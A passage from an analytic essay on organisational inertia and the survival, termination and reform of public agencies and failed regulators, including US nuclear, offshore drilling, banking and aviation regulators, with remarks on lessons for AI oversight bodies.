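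Firms' speed fell with age. The fitted drop over the first ten years was about 8 units when each firm was compared with its own past, but about 2.6 when firms were compared within the same year, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Both fitted curves turn upwards at around 20 years, but 98% of the observations are of firms younger than that.

The measure averages over a firm's whole portfolio, including old patents that have not moved at all, so a firm with a hundred patents will seem slower than one with five even if its latest invention is just as novel. This is less of a concern because the researchers controlled for the number of patents and got the same main result with other measures of speed. Interpreting the result as structural inertia also requires assuming that a firm's patents reflect its internal structure and that biotechnology firms always change about as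 fast as they can. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* defends both assumptions as reasonable for this industry but does not test them.

The article also proposes a mechanism. In a new organisation everyone is new, and nobody is attached to the way things work. As staff stay longer, they come to take the organisation's arrangements for granted and resist changes to them. This resistance slows change, so the arrangements last longer and people become even more attached to them.

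Turnover limits this process. If an organisation replaces 20% of its staff each year at random, average tenure rises to 2.7 years after five years and levels off at 4 years. At 40% turnover, it levels off at 1.5 years. According to Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos, an organisation with high turnover might stay fast enough to avoid obsolescence altogether, if its surroundings do not change too fast. Their model leaves out the knowledge an organisation loses through high turnover.

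Their model also implies that an organisation that changes less than it could, even for one year, will change more slowly in every later year than if it had kept going, because its staff have had longer to settle in. However, the researchers warn against relying on constant small changes to stay adaptable, citing evidence that firms with a long history of incremental improvement are particularly bad at changing their core.

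Outside high technology, the link between age and inertia is inconsistent. Kelly and Amburgey studied four kinds of core change in airlines: widening or narrowing the mix of passengers, mail and freight, and entering or leaving other lines of business. Older airlines were less likely to narrow their mix or diversify into other lines of business, but age had no clear effect on the other two changes. Kelly and Amburgey also cite two Toronto studies, one of 389 voluntary organisations and one of 756 day care centres, which found that older organisations were more likely to change their core. They suspect that these kinds of organisation had not existed long enough for age to matter much. That may be right, but these studies do not give enough support to the general claim that older organisations change less.

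### The cost of changing and the value of having changed

Whether an organisation can change is a separate question from whether it should. Early tests of the claim that core change is dangerous gave inconsistent results. To make sense of them, William Barnett and Glenn Carroll proposed in 1995 to distinguish the process of change (the disruption of moving from one state to another) from its content (the difference between the old state and the new one). *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002) explains that ecologists assume the process always does harm in the short term, while the content may help or hurt.

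Suppose a hypothetical organisation faces a steady 6% risk of failure each year because of its outdated core. A better core would cut this to 3%, but reorganising would add six percentage points in the first year, four in the second and two in the third.

| Share still alive after | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old core | 94% | 83% | 78% | 54% |
| Change the core | 91% | 80% | 78% | 65% |

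A researcher who followed organisations for only three years after a change would conclude that change makes them more likely to fail, whereas one who followed them for ten years would conclude the opposite. Both would be combining the effect of the process of changing with the effect of what the organisation changed to. If an organisation in a fast-moving field changed again before the fourth year, it would have faced the added risk of failure from the first change and gained little of the benefit.

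The best evidence for this pattern comes from *Resetting The Clock* (1993), a study by Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. When a newspaper changed, its risk of failure rose immediately and then declined over time. The effect also depended on the newspaper's age when it changed. These results fit fairly well with Hannan and Freeman's comparison between the risks of changing an organisation and those of starting a new one.

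In the airline study, by contrast, none of the four core changes altered an airline's chance of failing. But Kelly and Amburgey counted every change an airline had ever made, however long ago, so they could easily have missed a brief rise in risk like the one in Finland. They also suggest that airlines with practice at changing had developed routines for it.

Other studies found that the effect of a change depended on what changed. Kelly and Amburgey cite a 1986 study of voluntary organisations in Toronto, which found that a new service area or sponsor raised the risk of failure, but new goals or a new structure did not. Replacing the chief executive, which they treat as a peripheral change, was associated with a lower risk.

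Beck and colleagues list several later studies that found short-term harm from organisational change and several that found the opposite. They attribute much of the disagreement to the fact that a firm's performance also affects whether it changes. Expansion can look beneficial even when it does damage, because successful firms expand. Struggling firms replace their leaders, which can make a helpful appointment look harmful. Beck and colleagues propose comparing each firm with itself before and after the change. When they did this with four data sets, including one of start-ups in and around Munich, the results differed dramatically from those of standard methods.

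This remedy works for growth or profit, which can be measured every year, but not for survival, because an organisation dies only once and leaves no later period to compare. The studies of core change and death are therefore more exposed to this bias than studies of growth would be, and researchers cannot easily remove it.

The same problem affects the idea that organisations get better at changing. In both the Finnish and the airline data, an organisation that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, a pattern Kelly and Amburgey call momentum. But Beck and colleagues point out that some organisations may be more prone to change from the start, in which case their first change did not cause the next. Knowing which explanation is right would be useful, because a safety institution could train itself to change only if practice helps.

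Together, the studies make it plausible that risk rises temporarily after core change, but they do not show that this is generally true. Whether the new state is worth that risk depends heavily on circumstances, and regulation seems to be one of the most important.

Heather Haveman's 1992 study of California savings and loan associations, which specialise in home mortgages, found that change helped them after a regulatory shock. But the kind of change mattered. Kelly and Amburgey describe an earlier manuscript of Haveman's on the same industry, in which three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five had no effect. In *Organizational Environments in Flux*, Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001) explain why a shock might make change more beneficial. An abrupt change in regulation disables an organisation's usual responses, so the old core loses much of its value and a new one is more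 likely to be an improvement.

Organisations do not always respond to a shock by changing. When the US government gave up control of airline entry, exit and prices in October 1978, Kelly and Amburgey expected carriers to change their strategies more often. Instead, the carriers became less likely to enter or leave other lines of business, possibly because they were putting their money back into flying. They were also redrawing their routes around hubs, introducing frequent-flyer schemes and negotiating two-tier labour agreements, but the study did not count any of these as core change.

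## Do public agencies survive by adapting?

Most of the evidence so far comes from organisations that depend on customers. Public agencies depend on politicians, who can fund an agency long after it has stopped being useful or close one that is doing good work. If agencies almost never end, selection can't improve government, so any improvement has to come from reforming existing agencies. If they end often, it matters why they end and whether adapting in time would have saved them.

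### Are agencies immortal?

Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a government bureau is, the less likely it is to die, because its ties to the groups it serves keep getting stronger. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by Herbert Kaufman, was an early test of this kind of claim. Of the US federal agencies he traced from 1923 to 1973, about 15% disappeared, or roughly 0.3% a year. Kaufman concluded that agencies were durable but not immortal, although a review of the book in the magazine *Reason*, "Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy", reported that he had answered yes.

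Kaufman's method favoured survivors. If a government had founded ten agencies in 1930 and closed six by 1960, he would have found the four survivors and missed the six closures. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, many of which carried out core functions of the state.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the first problem by starting from foundings. Using the *United States Government Manual*, he listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gave this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, corrected the data and removed agencies that were always meant to be temporary. They counted 227 endings among 398 agencies, or 57%.

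The Dutch political scientist Arjen Boin and colleagues later studied two other populations of public organizations. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 bodies founded from 1933 to 1936 under the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent agencies, those outside the main departments, from 1933 to 2011.

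The share of agencies that ended is a poor basis for comparing these studies, because the studies cover periods of different lengths and many agencies were still young when the records stopped. A better measure is the number of endings divided by agency-years, where each agency contributes one agency-year for every year it existed. Lewis's data include 251 endings over 6,477 agency-years, so the average hazard, or rate of ending, was 3.9% a year.

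| Population | Agencies | Ended | Share ended | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman's agencies, alive in 1923 | about 180 | 27 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Agencies founded 1946–97 | 426 | 251 | 59% | 3.9% |
| The same, corrected and without temporary agencies | 398 | 227 | 57% | 3.6% |
| New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 | 63 | 47 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Independent agencies, 1933–2011 | 142 | 74 | 52% | 1.5% |

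Some agencies clearly don't survive, but these studies' estimates of the yearly risk range from 0.3% to 3.9%, a thirteen-fold difference. At the lowest rate, 97% of agencies would survive a decade, compared with only 67% at the highest.

### What counts as an ending?

Some of this range reflects real differences between the populations. Lewis's list, for instance, includes bureaus inside departments, which are easier to close than independent agencies. But the researchers also used different rules to decide when an agency had ended.

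Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it and all its functions, or changed its name, location and functions together. In the second case, staff and some of the work could continue. Carpenter and Lewis also required a change in personnel and organisation. The New Deal study looked for a new name, a different organisation chart and new leadership, and counted mergers and splits as endings.

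Whether a reorganized agency counts as a new one depends on the rule a study uses. In 1949 the government moved the US National Archives into a larger agency, renamed them and gave them new responsibilities for federal records. Lewis counted this as the birth of a new agency. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen did not, because the same director still ran the same staff in the same building. By the definitions used here it was a reform, but Lewis's rule would have added a founding and at least one ending to the New Deal data.

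Even when an agency has clearly been abolished, most of its work may continue. Congress closed two science agencies in the Interior Department in 1995. It eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. It also closed the National Biological Service, but moved most of the staff and functions to the US Geological Survey. Lewis notes that the government rarely gives up an activity once a law has established it, so functions usually pass to another agency.

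Agencies may also be replaced more often than the study of independent agencies suggests. Boin and colleagues classified only three of the 74 endings as replacement by an agency with similar functions. But their list includes at least five agencies that ended on the day a successor in the same field began, such as the National Housing Agency in 1947 and the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies and ranked their definitions of termination from those that favour continuity to those that favour discontinuity. At the continuity end, an Irish study found that 37% of agencies had ended, or 0.4% for each year it covered. At the discontinuity end, a British study counted 109 of 153 agencies as ended within 23 years, or 3.1% a year. These yearly figures divide the share that ended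 by the length of the study, so they are lower than true hazard rates. Ireland and Britain also differ in ways other than how researchers defined an ending. Still, the review found a worrying tendency for researchers who expect politics to explain endings to use definitions that count more political acts as endings.

Kuipers and colleagues propose recording every "transition" separately, including name changes, moves, mergers, splits and abolitions, so that other researchers can apply whichever definition suits their question. Until someone does this, readers should not take a statement that half of all agencies end within a few decades to mean that half of all public functions disappear.

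### When do politicians close an agency?

In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians mostly hear about an agency when it fails badly or acts against their wishes, because good work rarely makes the news and few voters contact their representative to praise an agency. When politicians create an agency, they know how often an average one causes them trouble but not how often this one will. Closing it is expensive and hard to undo, so they wait for evidence.

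In a simplified version of the model, politicians keep a score for an agency of age t:

score = losses so far − (average agency's yearly losses × t)

They close the agency when its score first passes a threshold, which is higher than the cost of closing it. Suppose an average agency has one scandal every five years, each scandal costs one unit, and the threshold is 2. An agency with a scandal in each of its first three years scores 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and closes. An agency with three scandals spread over fifteen years scores 3 − 3 = 0 and survives.

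The model predicts that the hazard starts low, because even a bad agency needs time to build a record. It then rises as evidence accumulates, and falls once the worst agencies have gone. The data fit this shape, which resembles the liability of adolescence. The hazard peaked at about five years, although the hazards in the second and fifth years were statistically indistinguishable and the peak came later in some fitted curves. An oversight body founded in late 2023 will be five years old in late 2028.

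Carpenter and Lewis also predicted, counterintuitively, that governments would close fewer agencies when money was short, because closing an agency costs money at first. Governments have to pay off staff, move programmes and win over opponents. In their estimates, an additional $100 billion of federal deficit (in 1995 dollars) was associated with a hazard of closure about a third lower. The model is weakened by its assumption that politicians can only keep an agency or close it. They can also reform it, which would change both its record and their reasons for waiting.

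Party politics is a more obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Lewis found that an agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The hazard was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. He estimated that it rose by 236% when control passed completely from one party to the other.

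Among the 142 independent agencies, however, Boin and colleagues found that agencies had a lower risk of being terminated under an unfriendly president (hazard ratio 0.42). Of the bodies in the New Deal group that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress, the party that had created them. Presidents may find it easier to attack their opponents' agencies inside departments than outside them, which would reconcile the results. But revenge by the other party does not explain why agencies end in general.

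### Does a new mission protect an agency?

Boin and colleagues tested whether agencies that adapted lived longer, which none of the results above shows. They treated a change of mission as a sign of adaptation. Each year, agencies send the *Government Manual* a description of themselves that includes their purposes, and the researchers counted the purposes added and removed since the previous year's description. This is close to a direct test of structural inertia theory in government, because mission comes first in Hannan and Freeman's list of core features.

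Missions did not change in about 93% of agency-years. Forty-two agencies never changed theirs, while 13 did so at least 20 times.

The researchers also classified a change as proactive if it came one or two years before a law affecting the agency, and reactive if it came one or two years after. They then estimated hazard ratios with a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each characteristic and lets the baseline vary with age in any way.

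The table gives their main estimates. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the article.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the smallest quarter | 3.2 | 1.9–5.2 |
| Sunset clause | 2.7 | 1.3–5.5 |
| Each step towards a weaker legal origin | 1.56 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Mission change in the year before legislation | 7.4 | 3.2–17 |
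| Mission change up to two years after legislation | 0.12 | 0.01–1.0 |
| Each purpose added to the mission | 0.43 | 0.1–1.9 |
| Each purpose removed from the mission | 1.2 | 0.7–2.0 |
| No change of mission | 2.4 | 0.2–30 |

Legal origin has four levels: an act of Congress, a reorganisation plan, an executive order, and a departmental or military order. Each step down this list multiplies an agency's hazard by 1.56, so an agency founded by executive order has about 2.4 times the hazard of one founded by an act. If it also has a small budget, its hazard is nearly eight times that of a larger agency founded by an act. Some of the effect of sunset clauses is to be expected, since many agencies with these clauses ended when their founders had intended.

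Neither changing the mission nor leaving it alone had a statistically significant effect on survival. This casts some doubt on management writers' advice that agencies keep reinventing themselves, but it does not support structural inertia theory either. The estimate for not changing is so imprecise that inertia could have cut the hazard by four fifths or multiplied it many times over. The study could easily have missed a large effect of adaptation.

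### Is it dangerous to act early?

The timing results were stronger. Boin and colleagues concluded that proactive change is very risky and that an agency does best to wait for legislation and then follow it. They suggest that an unprompted change of mission draws political attention and makes an agency look troubled. They also think reorganising is so costly that sensible leaders avoid it until they have to.

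The finding is weaker than a ratio of 7.4 makes it look, but if it is right, it is bad news for any oversight body that tries to stay ahead of AI.

This finding rests on very few cases. The article's summary statistics imply that only about 50 of the 4,885 agency-years involved a mission change in the year before legislation, and that about five agencies ended in those years. At the average hazard, fewer than one would have ended. The evidence for waiting is even weaker. About 60 agency-years followed the reactive pattern over two years, and roughly one agency ended in them, as the average hazard would predict. Waiting appears protective only after the model adjusts for other variables, some of which overlap because an agency subject to frequent legislation can be late for one law and early for the next.

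The categories also depend on hindsight, because a leader who changes a mission does not know whether Congress will legislate next year. If it doesn't, the change counts as neither proactive nor reactive. So the study picked out mission changes that happened to come shortly before a law, rather than comparing leaders who acted early with leaders who waited. Congress may well be more likely to legislate about an agency in trouble. Such an agency might rewrite its mission to try to save itself, then close for the same reasons that prompted the change. Research on firms has the same problem.

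Another difficulty is that Boin and colleagues do not say whether they counted laws that abolished an agency. If they did, some "proactive" changes were changes made in an agency's final years, and the link with termination is partly built into the measure. Reactive agencies had by definition survived the law they were reacting to, and a law that leaves an agency in place may be a sign that Congress supports it.

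Mission statements are also an imperfect guide to what agencies do. An agency can add a purpose to its entry in the *Manual* and carry on as before, or overhaul its methods without changing its stated mission. Boin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many small changes to policies and tools might be a more effective way to adapt. An AI testing institute that replaced all its tests in a year could show no change in such data.

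Finally, the study uses legislation as a proxy for every change in an agency's environment. The researchers assumed that outside changes eventually lead to laws, though they admit that Congress's recent inactivity makes this doubtful. In a field like AI, the technology may change several times before a legislature acts, so an agency that responded promptly to the technology would seem, in these data, to have adapted too early.

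The study still offers no evidence that politicians reward agencies for acting ahead of them. Leaders who want to act early will need a reason other than their agency's survival.

### Protection that changes with age

An agency that doesn't adapt may still survive if it was designed to be hard for opponents to close. Lewis found that agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to be closed at any given time as those founded by executive action. The New Deal study tested whether such protections last. Its 63 bodies were all founded under one president during one crisis, so they shared many founding conditions that vary between agencies in other studies.

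About half of the 63 lasted no more than 12 years, but 20 survived for at least 50. Several design features had opposite effects in youth and old age. A board or commission at the head of an agency, for example, had an estimated hazard ratio of

exp(3.447 − 1.851 × ln t)

where t is the agency's age in years. The ratio is about 4 at age three, 1 at about six and a half, and 0.12 at age twenty. Independence from an existing department followed a similar pattern and became protective after about five and a half years. Being close to the president did the reverse, protecting agencies at first and endangering them later.

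These figures come from a model with many variables and only 47 endings, so the exact turning points are not very reliable. But a reversal is plausible, because a new body may need a powerful patron while it builds a reputation and later suffer from being identified with that patron. If so, a founder who considered only the next election might choose a structure that shortened the body's life.

Sunset clauses had no statistically significant effect in this study, but they multiplied the hazard by 2.7 among the 142 independent agencies. Only 11 of the New Deal bodies had one, so the smaller study could have missed an effect. Some of the 11 outlived their clauses, since a sunset clause forces a decision about a body's future but doesn't determine the outcome. Boin and colleagues suggest that a planned ending might discourage critics from attacking a body that seems about to disappear, or push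 its staff to prove that the government still needs it.

Since design could not fully explain survival, the researchers recommended giving agencies enough flexibility to adapt, though they had not measured adaptation. When Boin and other colleagues measured it six years later, they found no clear benefit.

### Do agencies crowd each other out?

Organisational ecologists have another explanation for survival that does not depend on what any one agency does. Their theory of density dependence predicts that as the number of organisations in a population grows, their death rate first falls and then rises. It falls at first because, for example, early successes reveal a demand that others can also meet. Beyond a certain population size, the organisations compete for limited resources and more of them fail.

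van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, applied the theory to the same 142 independent agencies. The number alive in any year ranged from 47 to 75. If N is that number, their main model multiplies the hazard by

exp(−0.62N + 0.0047N²)

which is lowest at N = 0.62 / (2 × 0.0047), or about 66 agencies. With 75 agencies the hazard is about 1.5 times as high as at 66, while with 47 it is more than five times as high. Agencies founded when many others already existed also had a higher hazard throughout their lives.

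The evidence for crowding is weaker than the curve makes it look. The estimate for the squared term, which makes the curve turn upwards, is 0.47 with a standard error of 0.26 (in the article's scaling). That is just short of significance at the usual two-sided 5% level, although the researchers mark it as significant. The number of agencies also passed 66 in 1973 and never fell below it afterwards, so the rising part of the curve describes the decades since 1973. Anything else that made agencies less secure in that period could produce the same pattern.

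Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues also report that crowding raises an agency's hazard of ending almost only after the president who founded it has left office. In that version of the model, an increase from 70 to 75 agencies makes the hazard 23 times as high. That estimate is hard to believe. If the hazard were 1.5% at 70 agencies, it would be about 35% at 75, or some 26 endings a year, while no year in the record had more than six. This suggests that the data are insufficient to estimate the model reliably. It is still plausible that agencies lose protection when their founder leaves, which would help to explain why young agencies are vulnerable.

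A broader objection to borrowing this theory from business is that public agencies often have no direct competitor. Restaurants on the same street sell similar meals to the same customers, whereas a nuclear inspectorate and an arts fund do different jobs. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues reply that agencies still compete for money and political support. That is reasonable, but their measure of the money available, federal revenue, had no statistically significant effect on survival. Carpenter and Lewis found that deficits made closures less likely, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies die when money is scarce. Lewis found that agencies faced a lower risk of closure in periods when the government was adding agencies faster, although yearly growth is a different measure from the total number of agencies.

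### Selection by politicians

Kuipers and colleagues agree that agencies compete fiercely for limited budgets. They argue that agencies differ from businesses mainly because politicians can also close them deliberately, for ideological or electoral reasons.

Politicians rarely see how reliable an agency is, which weakens an important assumption in Hannan and Freeman's argument, that unreliable organisations are more likely to die. From the twelve studies, Kuipers and colleagues conclude that the safest agencies are regulators founded by law that have lasted at least 12 years, while new or adolescent advisory bodies founded by executive order are much more exposed. None of these traits is a measure of competence. An agency's age may partly reflect past performance, but its legal basis and function mostly reflect decisions made at its founding.

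Agencies can still be inert for the internal reasons Hannan and Freeman described, such as specialised staff and established routines. But without a market, selection may not remove those that fall behind. Congress created the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply the nation's airships. According to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Congress did not eliminate the reserve until 1995, decades after airships had stopped mattering.

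An agency that oversees a technology therefore has to keep up with both the technology and the politicians who decide whether the agency continues. Studies of agency survival measure only its success with the politicians. If leaders simply followed the advice to wait for Congress, their agency might last longer while its knowledge went out of date. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and the agency needs another year to revise its mission. If the length of the tasks that AI models can handle doubles every six months, it would grow 64-fold before the revision was complete.

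## When a regulator fails, is it reformed or replaced?

Studies of agency survival count every ending, including those unrelated to poor performance. Regulators that fail in public are a narrower test of selection, because politicians have both the evidence and a motive to replace them. The table compares five of them. The time taken runs from the event that prompted the change to the date the new arrangement or law took effect.

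| Regulator | What set off the change | In effect | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Years of criticism | January 1975 | No clear starting date | Abolished, with two successors |
| US Minerals Management Service | Deepwater Horizon explosion, April 2010 | October 2011 | 17 months | Split in three |
| US Office of Thrift Supervision | Failure of Washington Mutual, September 2008 | July 2011 | 34 months | Abolished, work divided among other regulators |
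| UK Financial Services Authority | Run on Northern Rock, September 2007 | April 2013 | 66 months | Renamed, and lost part of its work |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | First Boeing 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | December 2020 | 26 months | Kept and reformed |

At the rates given earlier, the length of tasks that AI can handle would double at least twice in the time that even the quickest of these changes took.

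### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, according to *Governing Legislation*, a page from the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. During the 1960s critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974 supporters of nuclear power agreed with the critics that separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation.

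The break-up itself was quick. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), the official historians of the two successor bodies, President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974 and the new agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The NRC took over all of the AEC's licensing and regulatory functions, along with their staff and most of the existing rules. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner.

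Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. It also found traces of the AEC's promotional outlook in the NRC's regulation. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but President Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power, so the agency that had replaced the AEC needed reform itself within about five years.

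The NRC has lasted more than half a century, and Congress still revises the law it works under. A 2024 act brought fusion machines explicitly within that law and gave the NRC new ways to strengthen its workforce.

### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. A month later the Interior Secretary ordered the agency to be split up. By October 2011 one office collected revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) enforced safety rules. The Interior Department divided the existing regulations between the two bureaus.

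BSEE's daily work changed much more slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the bureau almost six years after the explosion. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE still relied on policies and procedures from before the disaster and had not updated its methods for investigating incidents.

In 2012, BSEE began developing a way to identify the riskiest production facilities so that it could improve its inspections, but it halted the pilot in 2016 because the risk model's usefulness was doubtful and the inspection protocols were unclear. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff* describes how headquarters had made poor use of what experienced regional employees knew. The bureau had inherited people its leaders could have learned from, whereas inertia theory treats long-serving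 staff mainly as a source of resistance.

In 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government operations. 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* recounts that by 2021, after a programme of more than 180 actions, GAO judged that BSEE had met all the criteria for removal from the list. The old agency's weaknesses had therefore lasted about a decade after it was replaced. Others remained in 2024, when GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* reported that BSEE did not effectively make companies meet deadlines for dismantling old wells and platforms. Its citations were essentially warnings, and it rarely imposed fines.

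The separation of leasing from safety lasted less than 15 years. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The order's stated aims are safety, efficiency and better oversight (Department of the Interior, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*). Leading Democrats asked for an investigation because they were concerned that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

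It is too early to judge the merged agency by its results. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Update on the transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* (2026) reproduces a notice in which the department promised that existing requirements would stay in force throughout the transition. In August the department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling. But this was the Trump administration's second attempt to do so, according to Anchondo's *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (2026). The first came while the bureaus were still separate, so their separation had not protected the rules from political pressure.

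Legal form may help explain why the nuclear split has lasted and the offshore one has not. Congress created the NRC by statute, whereas one Interior Secretary created the offshore bureaus by order and another ended them the same way. This fits Lewis's finding that agencies founded by statute are harder to close, though two cases can't establish it.

### Banks and savings institutions

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989 to regulate American savings institutions. It replaced the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which the savings and loan crisis had discredited. Fees from the institutions it supervised funded the OTS, and Washington Mutual alone paid up to 15% of them. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. Government inspectors later found that OTS examiners had repeatedly noticed the bank's problems but not forced it to fix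 them.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) failed to respond to problems it had already noticed. Congress abolished it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Most of its staff moved to the regulators of national banks and of insured deposits, with temporary job protection, and its rules stayed in force until those regulators changed them. The Federal Reserve took over the supervision of companies that owned savings institutions. Inspectors followed the handover closely, but they mainly checked whether it was going to plan, so their work provides little evidence on whether supervision improved.

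Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had a similar crisis. Northern Rock suffered a run in 2007, and the FSA's own auditors found its supervision of the bank unacceptable. Larger banks failed in 2008. The government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the FSA. In April 2013 a new authority at the Bank of England took over supervising the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over policing how firms treat their customers.

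Legally, however, the FCA is the same corporation as the FSA. Parliament renamed it, and it kept most of its staff and much of its rulebook. By the definitions used here, this was a reform combined with the transfer of one function to another body, although ministers and newspapers called it abolition.

The FCA later failed in the area it had kept. London Capital & Finance, which had sold high-risk bonds to more than 11,000 members of the public, collapsed in 2019. A former judge, Elizabeth Gloster, investigated for the government and found that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. Staff had received warnings about the firm but had not connected them.

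### Aviation

The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and Boeing had withheld important information about the software. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient.

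Congress nevertheless kept the FAA. A December 2020 law required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. The FAA kept its staff and existing rules, and it still delegates certification work to manufacturers.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that should have held it. The Transportation Department's inspector general then found that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective. The 2020 reform mainly concerned aircraft design, and the missing bolts were a manufacturing fault, so this does not prove that the reform failed. But it does suggest that the FAA corrected the weakness exposed by the previous accident and did not correct a related one.

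The FAA responded much faster in 2024 than it had after the crashes. Within three weeks of the blowout, it had refused to let Boeing expand production of the 737 MAX. It already had the power to do this, so it did not have to wait for Congress. An existing regulator with broad powers can act faster than a legislature can create a new one, if its leaders are willing to use those powers.

### What a successor inherits

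Replacing the regulator made a substantive difference in some of these cases. The AEC and the Minerals Management Service each had a conflict of interest that a new mandate could reduce immediately. But the same people continued much of the work under the same procedures, and official reviewers were still finding similar faults years later.

Hannan and Freeman's list of core features helps explain this. A legislature can give a successor agency a new mission and form of authority on its first day, but it can't replace the skills and equipment as easily, because somebody has to inspect reactors and rigs in the meantime. Hannan and Freeman expect new organisations to escape the inertia of old ones, but a successor agency usually inherits much of the old one.

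Moving a failed regulator's staff and methods to a new agency is tolerable when the problem lies in the regulator's mission. But an AI testing body might fail because its tests no longer reveal what models can do, and a new agency with the same testers and tests would have the same problem.

The official reviews are also biased, because investigators usually arrive after an accident and so see regulators, new or old, at their worst. GAO's reviews of high-risk operations are better evidence because they follow a timetable. They recorded slow improvement at BSEE under sustained pressure from auditors, but nobody can observe how the old agency would have done under the same pressure.

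### What repeated restructuring does to the staff

The offshore regulators' staff have now been through two reorganisations in 15 years. Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017), in *More reforms, less innovation?*, studied how repeated reforms affect the culture of a public body. They expected restructuring to feel like a threat, so that managers would take decisions away from their subordinates and staff would stick to familiar routines to avoid standing out before the next reshuffle. They expected both reactions to discourage experiments.

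They examined 45 public bodies in Flanders, a largely self-governing region of Belgium. Senior managers rated how well innovation, risk-taking, willingness to experiment and creativity described their organisation, and the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. They took each body's reforms from a database covering 1980 to 2013 and scored its history as

score = sum over reforms of (strength ÷ years since the reform)²

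where strength is 3 for a major reform, such as absorbing part of another body, 2 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one, such as a new name. They then divided each score by the average for all bodies.

Bodies with higher reform scores had less innovative cultures. Each extra point was associated with a score 0.0138 lower on the culture index, so a difference of one standard deviation in reform history (2.85 points) was associated with a score about 0.04 lower, or 0.3 standard deviations. Managers may exaggerate how innovative their organisations are, so the researchers also marked down bodies that claimed an innovative culture but made little use of techniques such as customer surveys and quality standards. The difference was then 0.0151 per point.

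Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level. The most heavily reformed body also scored 16.3, against an average of 1.1. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, that single body accounts for about 64% of the variation in reform scores, so it could have strongly influenced the result. Wynen and colleagues report similar findings when they simply count reforms, which is somewhat reassuring.

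The score is also a poor measure of repetition. Before the division by the average, one major reform in 2012 scores 9, while a major reform in every year from 2003 to 2010 scores 2.7 in total. A high score may therefore reflect the effect of one recent reorganisation rather than the cumulative effect of many. Causation could also run the other way, because governments may reform their least innovative bodies most often. Wynen and colleagues think this unlikely because many of the reforms came from political fashion or government-wide programmes. Their explanation also remains untested, because they did not measure whether decisions had moved to the centre.

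The study left out reforms that created or ended a body, so its findings concern the harm from repeated reform and don't directly address replacement. It also accepts that a single reform can do good. It recommends giving a body enough time to recover before reorganising it again, which is reasonable but hard to do when the body's field changes every few months.

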